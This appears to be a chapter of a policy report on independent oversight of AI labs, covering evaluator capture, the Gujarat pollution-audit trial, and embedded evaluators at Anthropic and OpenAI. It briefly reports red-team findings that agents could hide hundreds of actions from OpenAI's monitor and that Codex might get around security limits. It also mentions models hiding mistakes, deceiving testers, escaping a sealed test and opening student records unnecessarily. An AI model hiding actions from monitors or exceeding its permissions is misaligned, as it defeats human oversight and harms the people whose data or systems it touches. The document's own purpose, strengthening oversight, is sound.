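A governor does not have to be fast about everything. It can review a decision afterwards if the lab can still reverse the decision and its consequences. Many decisions are only partly reversible:

| Decision | What remains after the lab reverses it | When the governor should review it |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | The money spent, and anything the model did during training | During the run, with pauses if the model misbehaves |
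| Give an internal model new permissions | Whatever the model did with them | Beforehand, if they let it affect outside systems or the lab's own security |
| Offer a model through the lab's servers | Help that users have already received, including harmful help | Beforehand for catastrophic risks, afterwards for minor ones |
| Publish a model's weights | Every copy that somebody has downloaded | Beforehand |

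Reviewing a training run in progress works only if somebody is watching for early signs like those OpenAI saw in May. A decision can also become harder to reverse over time. A lab can easily withdraw an internal model's permissions on the first day, but after six months much of the lab's work may depend on them.

A governor's own mistakes also differ in how easily they can be reversed. If it wrongly pauses an evaluation, the lab loses a few days and can resume. If it wrongly keeps a product off the market for months, customers may leave for good, and people who would have benefited go without it. A governor should therefore hear the lab's case before turning a short pause into a long ban.

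## How to stop the lab from switching off or replacing its governor

A lab that loses money because of a governor's order has a reason to want a weaker governor, and it may be able to get one without acting openly.

### Three kinds of switching and a quieter route

Switching off means ending the oversight by cancelling a contract, cutting off access or withdrawing money. Four labs let METR test their internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report discloses that any company could leave the project silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company dropped out.

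A lab can also end an evaluator's independence by buying it. thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire is one of the four organisations OpenAI chose in November 2026 to assess its models. OpenAI may only have wanted Goodfire's tools for examining the inside of models, but Goodfire could hardly have assessed its parent company independently.

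A lab can replace its governor with a milder one without dismissing anyone, by waiting for the contract to run out and hiring somebody else. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases even approves each member of an assessor's team.

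A lab can leave its overseer in place but change the rules, either by narrowing what the overseer may examine or by changing what counts as a failure. Labs have edited their own pledges this way, and they can do the same to an outsider's terms. In September 2026 Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The terms announced in November were narrower, and one critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them over time, but OpenAI alone decides whether that happens.

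An overseer may also go easy on a lab that has done nothing to influence it, because it hopes the lab will keep it or hire its staff. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement calls, such as which redactions it resisted. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole.

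Anthropic's arrangements with smaller evaluators create a similar temptation. SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. NDTV reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after SecureBio's current review. Starting small with a new partner is sensible, but it means SecureBio is reviewing the company that will decide whether it gets better terms.

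A self-interested overseer faces a calculation much like that of a lab deciding whether to keep a pledge. Let V be the value of future work with the lab, d the amount by which a harsh report lowers the chance of getting that work, r the chance that somebody exposes a soft report, and D what the overseer loses if that happens. Softening the report pays if

d × V > r × D

Suppose future work is worth $5 million to an evaluator, and an honest but harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. That report would cost the evaluator $1.5 million on average. If being exposed for writing a soft report would cost $10 million but has only a 5% chance of happening, a soft report would cost $0.5 million on average, so the evaluator gains by being soft. The value of future work, V, need not be money. It can also be access. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about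 $71 million in six months, but no donor can give it access to a lab's unreleased models.

### The removal test

Anyone can check an arrangement for these weaknesses by listing every way the lab could weaken the oversight and asking, for each one, whose consent the lab would need, how long it would take, and whether the public would find out.

Take an imaginary evaluator on a one-year contract that the lab pays for and may end. Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024), the company's general terms for suppliers, shows what such a contract might contain if nobody negotiated anything better. Anthropic may end the agreement whenever it likes, normally with immediate effect. The supplier has no matching right. It must stop work and hand over whatever it has produced, which belongs to Anthropic and counts as Anthropic's confidential information. Neither side may speak publicly about the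 agreement without the other's approval. These terms may be reasonable for a supplier of design work, and they are not the terms METR has, since Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. For an ordinary evaluator who signed them, the test would come out roughly like this:

| What the lab could do | Whose consent it needs | Time it takes | Would the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the contract early | Nobody's | A day | No |
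| Refuse access to files | Nobody's | A day | No |
| Keep the report unpublished | Nobody's | A day | No |
| Let the contract expire and hire a milder evaluator | The new evaluator's | Up to a year | Perhaps, if the next report names its authors |
| Narrow the scope of the next contract | The evaluator's, though refusing means losing the work | Up to a year | Only if somebody publishes both versions |
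| Hire the lead investigator | The investigator's | Weeks | Probably |
| Buy the evaluator | Its owners' | Months | Probably |

The acts in the top three rows are the most dangerous because the lab can do them alone, immediately and in secret. Ending the contract becomes slow and public if it runs for three years, only an arbitrator can end it early, and the lab must announce any attempt to end it 90 days ahead. If the evaluator may also publish its findings and a list of refused requests, the lab can still refuse access in a day without anyone's consent, but it can no longer do so secretly.

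*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) asks similar questions about joint testing by governments, including who controls the computing power and whether a participant could continue the evaluation. It applies them to Kenya's part in one exercise. Kenya contributed new test tasks on fraud and phishing, but the tests ran on the lead participant's platform, and the paper found no record of Kenya running any itself. A participant in that position may remain part of the exercise but be unable to test anything once the platform closes.

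The removal test lists powers that a lab may never use, and the lab may even give some of them up. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models in 2025 for breaking its terms of service, it said that OpenAI could still use them for safety evaluations, according to Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI's access to Claude models*. Writing that exception into a contract would be useful because it would then not depend on the lab's word. The test also misses that an overseer can become more lenient without any act by the lab. The best evidence of this comes from factories in western India.

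### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid the auditors. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their certification. Even so, plants reported paying about $480 for an audit that would cost around $800 to do properly at a typical textile factory, which suggests that some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

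Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, which they divided at random. About half kept the old system during 2009 and 2010. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
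- They paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings. The new system cut false passes by about 80%.

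Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them. This is probably the most important result for AI, because it shows that the same firms responded to different incentives, and that the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the trial's authors belong. But the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants emitting more than ten times the limit, and in under 10% of those against plants only slightly above it. Honest reports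 reduced pollution mainly at plants where the regulator was likely to act on them.

In terms of the inequality, random assignment and central payment bring d close to zero, repeat measurements raise r, and accuracy bonuses raise D. The trial tested these changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that they mattered, but the researchers had not randomised the timing. They doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since unmonitored auditors could have taken the extra money and still misreported.

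The package did not end false reporting, and Duflo and colleagues warn that its effects might fade after two years if the people doing the repeat measurements began to collude with auditors. Still, Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither the auditor nor the regulator any choice. India's national rules now also require random assignment, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

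An AI lab is harder to audit than a factory chimney, because two competent teams may reasonably disagree about whether a model is deceptive, whereas they should get similar numbers when they measure the same smoke. A second team could at least repeat a sample of the first team's tests on a saved copy of the model, which would catch invented or careless results but not a poor choice of tests.

### Accountants and rating agencies

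Large firms with a reputation to lose can also report falsely. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, conclude that Andersen ignored problems rather than upset a valuable client. In 2001, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, a partner who had objected to some of its accounting, Andersen took him off Enron matters. Enron had in effect replaced one overseer with a milder one without changing firms. Andersen's eventual loss, D, was the whole firm, but the risk of that loss did not deter it, perhaps because exposure seemed unlikely.

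Credit ratings offer broader evidence than a single collapse, because some agencies charge the companies they rate while others charge investors. Strobl and Xia (2011), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave the same companies. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Confidential good news from companies could also raise an agency's ratings, but it would not obviously explain why the gap grew with the business at stake. This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because nobody assigned the agencies at random, but it also suggests that assessors favour the companies that pay them.

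Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, draw on auditing in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear security. They say that auditors chosen by the company they audit tend to be lenient so that it will hire them again, while publicly appointed auditors have a reason to do good work so that they will be reappointed. They did not measure how well each system performed, and they note that many publicly appointed auditors also have conflicts of interest, such as consulting work.

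### What each remedy blocks and costs

A pooled levy stops a lab from punishing an evaluator by withholding its fee. Koivula and Tlaie would have each company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest, into a fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the assessors. But they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own association, provide the first money, and a lab could stop contributing unless a law made the levy compulsory. The labs could also pay more in total, because the fund is partly meant to buy more thorough assessments than they would have chosen.

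Random assignment prevents a lab from choosing a lenient evaluator, but it needs a reasonably large pool. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year. Few organisations can assess a frontier model, and a specialist in biological weapons cannot stand in for a specialist in deception. If only three evaluators qualify and one of them is lenient, the lab still gets the lenient one a third of the time. A public body could match skills better if it appointed evaluators without a lottery, but Stein and colleagues note that public tendering is inflexible.

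A fixed term protects an overseer from dismissal halfway through an awkward investigation. If the lab also has no say in renewal, the overseer has no reason to please it in the final months. The drawback is that a mediocre overseer may stay for years. The length of the term matters too, because an evaluator needs time to learn how a lab works, as METR's repeated corrections at OpenAI suggest. Duflo and colleagues think assignments longer than a year may be better for complex clients.

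Rotation forces a change of overseer after a set period, which keeps the two sides from growing too close, but it removes tough overseers as well as lenient ones. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors did little good while plants could pick the next one. After Enron's collapse, three former chairmen of the American securities regulator testified in favour of compulsory auditor rotation, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation seems worthwhile for AI labs only if someone other than the lab chooses the next overseer.

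If the lab can dismiss the evaluator only for cause, the contract lists the acceptable grounds, such as leaking secrets, hiding a conflict of interest or repeatedly making serious errors, and excludes unfavourable findings. The lab may have to tolerate someone it distrusts while an arbitrator considers the case. It could reduce the danger by immediately suspending one person's access, provided that the evaluator can send a replacement.

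A notice requirement is easier to adopt than any of these. The lab must announce that it is ending the arrangement and give its reasons, and the evaluator keeps its access for, say, 90 days and publishes a final report. The lab can still leave, but it has to do so publicly. It could also stay and withhold evidence, so *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends letting evaluators report insufficient evidence as a valid finding.

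A ban on later employment at the lab is meant to stop the governor's staff from favoring the lab in the hope of a job there. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and labs, public registers of conflicts, and limits on the other services that auditors may sell to a lab. They also note that many frontier AI experts hold shares in the labs. Strict rules would therefore exclude many of the people best able to do the work, and others might turn down a job that barred them from better-paid ones. An evaluator could pay its former staff during a cooling-off year, which would make the ban fairer but more expensive.

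If only a few of these remedies are achievable, outside selection and public notice are probably the best place to start. Outside selection removes much of the reason to be lenient, and public notice takes almost no effort. But all seven remedies mainly protect an overseer who is already inside the lab. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026), an AI auditor, recounts finding that a university's chatbot had opened students' personal records without needing to. The university kept no official record of the incident, and she learned of it only because the university had chosen to hire her. She wants the law to require independent audits, including of test environments. A lab could not end such an audit by cancelling a contract, though it could still lobby to change the law.

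### Who should be able to remove the governor

A governor that nobody can remove may be incompetent or abusive. If Gujarat had given its existing auditors secure jobs in 1996, it would have protected firms that made up their readings. An evaluator might also leak secrets, pursue a grudge or demand so many documents that researchers cannot work. Labs are right to want a way to remove a bad governor, but they should have to persuade somebody else to do it.

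Whoever can dismiss the governor should not gain from lenient oversight, which rules out the lab and its rivals. If possible, it should also not be the body that appointed the governor, because people are slow to admit that they chose badly. An arbitration panel or a certifying agency could hold this power over a private evaluator. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* (2025) describes a government-appointed agency that certifies India's environmental auditors and monitors their performance. If the governor is a public regulator, someone in government must have the power to dismiss its head, which brings a risk of political interference.

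The panel needs evidence other than the lab's displeasure, and repeat tests can provide some. Suppose independent checkers plant ten known faults in a test system. Other evaluators usually find eight, but the one the lab complains about finds three. An evaluator that normally catches 80% of faults would find three or fewer less than once in 1,000 such tests, so the panel would have good grounds to act. If the evaluator found nine, the complaint would look more like an attempt to get rid of a competent evaluator.

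Removing a governor should not leave the lab without one. A deputy can take over the same day while the body that appointed the governor, not the lab, chooses a successor. Otherwise a lab could escape oversight for months by winning one justified complaint against its governor.

Sometimes a bad governor should be repaired rather than removed. Gujarat's manufacturers went to court to end the audits, arguing that they were useless because the pollution board never acted on the reports. They had a point, but in 2010 the state's High Court kept the audits and ordered the board to start using them, according to a Harvard Kennedy School (2016) teaching case.

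## Embedded evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators work inside a lab, with access close to an employee's. They can read internal documents as staff write them and ask the staff what they meant.

The idea caught on quickly. On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on the subject, which also linked to supportive posts by Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

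Those posts didn't settle who would be let in, what they could examine, whom they could question, what they could publish, or what would happen if they found something bad. The labs and the evaluators negotiated these terms in private. According to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, and Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

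### The terms side by side

Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work. OpenAI announced four evaluators on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. OpenAI agreed on different terms with each, and the terms for Apollo and Transluce are the best documented.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four evaluators |
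|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR employees | Six from Apollo. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Internal systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A separate list for each evaluator |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything not on the list, unless OpenAI agrees to add it |
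| Staff | May share what they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from the excluded categories | Apollo and Transluce may speak to people OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto. Anthropic may redact narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence. Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Disputes | METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Transluce may appeal to OpenAI's executives and to a board committee |

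The labs differ most in the access they give by default. Anthropic lets evaluators see whatever its own risk teams can see, with listed exceptions, whereas OpenAI lists what each evaluator may see. If METR found that a model had learned to hide its mistakes, and suspected that the behavior began in an earlier training run, it could probably check the earlier records at Anthropic without asking. At OpenAI it would have to request them, and OpenAI could refuse.

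An embedded evaluator can do serious work within a narrow scope. METR's main task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will set its own priorities within that run and can adjust its searches and experiments as it learns more. A small team with a deadline may get further by studying one run than by trying to cover the whole company. But OpenAI chose the run, and Mother Jones found a footnote in which the company acknowledged that the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

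Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the terms of its access, which it describes as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This reporting requirement is a good one because it lets OpenAI refuse requests but makes unreasonable refusals embarrassing.

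### Interviews, publication and bad findings

Documents rarely record that a team was rushed or that somebody lost an argument, so evaluators need to talk to staff. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. An employee who wants to complain about a manager would therefore have to let the company know. OpenAI responds that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That helps when the evaluator knows whom to ask for, but an employee may know something the evaluator has never thought to ask about.

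Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can block a report from METR, Apollo or Transluce simply because it is unflattering. Their power to redact reports matters more. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information fixed in advance, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as accepting that METR may publicly characterise the redactions if it does not reveal what they cover. OpenAI can remove the evidence behind a conclusion, though Apollo can explain how much the removal weakens the case for that conclusion.

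The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying of OpenAI's terms. Outsiders particularly need to hear about these models, because an internal prototype was the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found in January that an unreleased model was deceiving its testers, it could not tell the public.

Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can raise complaints with the committee directly. In 2024 OpenAI gave this committee the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Transluce can therefore reach people with the power to delay a release, but they are part of OpenAI's own governance, and that power does not obviously extend to internal use. METR's main way to influence Anthropic is to publish its findings. The reported terms do not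 require either lab to change anything after a bad finding.

### The September promises and the five conditions

Transluce's own description shows that OpenAI has not delivered the "employee-like access" Altman promised. thezvi notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord calls only for an independent outside auditor or evaluator, a much easier standard to meet. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still provide the access Altman promised. Anthropic has come much closer to keeping Amodei's promise.

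The AI Evaluator Forum's letter offers a stricter yardstick. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They also include people who work at METR, Transluce and other evaluators, who would benefit if labs accepted it. The letter sets out five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent, with no other significant business with the lab and no payment that depends on their findings. METR takes no payment from Anthropic and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, though the labs supply computing or free use of their models. Two other choices look weaker. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, which has had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
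2. Labs should embed several organisations with different expertise. OpenAI does better here. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier scheme. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but can also publish without approval.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, should be able to speak to the board without a filter, and should face only time-limited redactions that protect critical interests. Transluce will document its conditions using a standard form from the Forum and can reach a board committee. Anthropic's redaction rules are closer to what the letter asks for.
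4. Labs should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or through funding. METR's donors protect its income, but either lab could retaliate by declining to renew access.
5. Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees who do comparable work, except for data belonging to customers and other third parties. Anthropic nearly meets this, but model architecture is its own secret rather than a third party's. OpenAI does not meet it.

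### What evaluators have found inside

By late November, METR had not labelled any publication as a product of its October arrangement with Anthropic, and Transluce was not due to start until early December. The best evidence therefore comes from earlier projects that gave outsiders similar access.

From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to attack the system that monitors its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get around security limits and act with all its user's permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

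This is a rare case in which outsiders' presence led to an identifiable change in what a lab did. The terms were poor for the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, everyone else got a broad summary, and the researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The fixes were also easy to agree on, because OpenAI wants its monitor to work. A finding that called for delaying a profitable model would be a harder test of outsiders' influence.

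In METR's longer and more ambitious study of Anthropic, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

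Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this at the start and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other labs how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, and it would apply to much of what embedded evaluators are likely to find. The public may often have to trust METR's conclusions instead of the lab's. That is an improvement, but METR's staff disagreed about some of the redacted evidence, and outsiders cannot judge who was right.

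The study's companion review shows more clearly what access can add. Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report in August that AI had sped up the company's work a good deal, though by a factor of less than two. METR had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Someone who had read only the public report would have been too confident that the factor was below two, and could not have known it.

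METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had crossed a threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish, one of Anthropic's leaders, replied publicly that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands against its safety policy. METR's findings are not yet known to have changed what Anthropic builds.

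Other labs have shown less evidence of embedded evaluation. Google and Meta took part in METR's test of internal models, which covered one month in early 2026. METR lists Google, Meta and Amazon, but not xAI, among its past partners in risk assessment.

### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

Anthropic likens its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison flatters Anthropic in one respect, because METR is there at the company's invitation, while a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. American law lets those examiners inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If they find dangerous practices, the regulator can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives.

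METR is better placed than bank examiners in another respect, because it can publish its findings. Examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential, so depositors may learn of a problem only when the bank fails.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, and that large banks get far more examiners. The comparison with banks only partly supports him. In 2012 the New York Times counted roughly 110 examiners from two regulators inside JPMorgan Chase, which had about 260,000 employees. That is about one examiner for every 2,400 employees. At the same ratio, six evaluators would be enough for a company of about 14,000 people, and Anthropic is probably smaller than that.

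The number of employees at a lab is a poor guide to the evaluators' workload, though, because the lab's AI agents produce far more records than its employees do. METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration took about 27 weeks of one person's time. Six people who did nothing else could finish perhaps ten such studies a year. They could examine a few questions very well but would have to leave the rest, so it matters a great deal who picks the questions.

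In 2012 JPMorgan's chief investment office lost more than $6 billion on trades run from London. The bank's 110 examiners had the legal right to inspect that office, but none was stationed there. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had left the trading portfolio's figures out of routine reports to its main regulator, and that the regulator had failed to pursue repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits.

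Examiners can also grow too close to a bank. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed the build-up to the financial crisis. Employees told him that examiners deferred to bankers and avoided confrontation, and one reported seeing examiners captured within weeks. Beim relied on fairly few interviews, so his report shows that the problem existed at the New York Fed but not how common it was.

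Larger studies give a more mixed picture. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared federal and state examiners, who take turns inspecting many American banks on a schedule fixed by rule. The federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. The study attributed much of the gap to state regulators' concern for their local economies, and found no support for the theory that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. This suggests that an examiner's current employer may matter more than the prospect of a job at the bank. Even so, since 2004 American law has made senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods in its rules for evaluators.

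### Evaluators with a government behind them

Government could give evaluators some of an examiner's backing by sending them into the labs. Leicht proposes that the American government empower third-party evaluators and secure their access to labs. They would investigate incidents and monitor each lab continuously, because many dangerous decisions concern how a lab trains its models, long before there is a product to test.

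Leicht gives several reasons for not using government officials. The government lacks people who can do the work. Its departments are competing for control of AI policy, so expertise built in one of them might go to waste if another won. Evaluators already know the labs' safety teams, who would probably stop talking if a security agency joined their chat channel. He also dislikes the idea of political officials in the daily business of private companies, and wants a layer between them.

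Leicht would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will pass one in time. As a stopgap, he proposes that the White House tell the labs it wants this access, and that the evaluators have the phone number of somebody in government who can intervene. Suppose an evaluator at a lab sees agents reaching the internet from a sealed test, and the team responsible wants to carry on. The agreements of October and November let the evaluator object and later publish, whereas under Leicht's plan the evaluator calls an official, who calls the lab's chief executive that afternoon.

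A phone call would be fast, but labs would comply out of fear of the administration rather than legal duty. Leicht admits that this is objectionable and replaces one concentration of power with another. An official who can ask a lab to stop can also ask an evaluator to look away, or harass a company that has fallen out of favour. The order that took Anthropic's models offline in June gave no details of the security concern, which suggests that the worry is realistic.

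Leicht argues that the danger of capture is greatest now, while labs decide whether to be evaluated at all, and that evaluators with a government mandate could be less friendly. He is probably right about the incentives, but Beim's interviews suggest that bank supervisors can become deferential even when the bank cannot dismiss them. Leicht accepts that this social pressure would remain. He suggests rotating evaluators and increasing their number, and thinks that government would have to supervise them.

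The shortage of evaluators is the most immediate obstacle. Leicht thinks METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one serious mistake or leak could damage oversight at both.

### The agreements against the four conditions

Both agreements meet the visibility condition better than any other. Anthropic's terms give METR broad access, though architecture is the main gap. Much of the value of embedding still depends on goodwill, such as whether busy employees volunteer what they know. Even so, Anthropic's terms are strong for as long as they last. OpenAI's terms give access to a useful but limited set of models and records, and anything further needs OpenAI's consent. They provide moderate visibility into the chosen subjects and little into the rest of the company.

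Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with their evaluators are partial successes on contestability. Anthropic has given up its veto and lets METR dispute redactions in public, but it can choose whether to answer. It did answer in November, though METR was then working under an earlier arrangement. At OpenAI, Transluce can formally appeal to a board committee, and Apollo can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm what employees have told Apollo. These are better routes for a dispute inside the company, but they do less for outside experts, who cannot challenge results about internal models they never see.

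Neither agreement does well on speed. METR's team at Anthropic can spot trouble within days because it already works inside the company, whereas METR reached OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident was over. But the team cannot pause anything, so a quick response to its warnings depends on Anthropic. OpenAI's evaluators cannot pause anything either, and much of their work concerns records of earlier training and tests. Their reports could improve the next model's safeguards but are unlikely to stop an emergency already under way.

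Both arrangements are weakest at preventing a lab from switching evaluators. Each lab chose its own, and nothing in the reported terms would stop it from choosing milder ones next time. Publicity would make it hard for Anthropic to drop METR quietly, because Anthropic has advertised the partnership and METR is free to publish. OpenAI hardly needs to dismiss its evaluators, since Transluce's six weeks end in January and Apollo's four months end in the spring. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

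## Competition among labs and among private verifiers

Some people propose two ways of using competition, rather than a few hand-picked evaluators, to keep labs careful. In the first, labs compete with each other, and a careless lab loses customers and staff to a careful one. In the second, government-licensed private verifiers compete to certify labs. Both depend on market diversity, meaning several independent organisations that can check, compete with or replace one another.

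### The case for rivalry between labs

In September 2026, three days after Amodei urged the industry to slow down, Mark Zuckerberg replied that labs already had enough reason to be careful. According to Thomas's *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (2026), he argued that a lab that neglects alignment will fall behind because customers want models they can trust, and that a lab whose models cause harm faces "significant" liability. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent to strengthen its security without asking rivals to do the same. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a conference that the industry needs no new laws because "the market forces are already there", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss ‘confident’ industry can police AI safety* (2026). Zee News' *Pace yourself vs Stop Frankenstein* reports more of his remarks, including that a company unsure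 of its product's safety should not release it. Nvidia gains when labs build faster because it sells them chips, but the argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

Rival labs can be unusually capable critics because they have the staff and computing power to test one another's models, and little reason to protect a competitor's reputation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results, including unflattering ones. Having several good labs also makes it less disruptive to stop one of them. If a regulator suspends a model, a hospital that relies on it can switch to another lab's. The regulator might not dare to act if there were only one supplier.

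An economic theory suggests that competition may need surprisingly few firms. *Contestable Markets* (Baumol 1982) defines a contestable market as one with free entry and costless exit. (This is different from being able to contest a decision.) A newcomer can match the existing firms' technology and, if it leaves, recover whatever it spent to enter. If the only airline on a route doubled its fares, a rival with a leased plane could undercut it, make a profit and move the plane elsewhere once fares fell. The first airline knows this, so it keeps its fares low even without a competitor. By analogy, a few labs might be enough if newcomers could quickly replace one that customers had stopped trusting.

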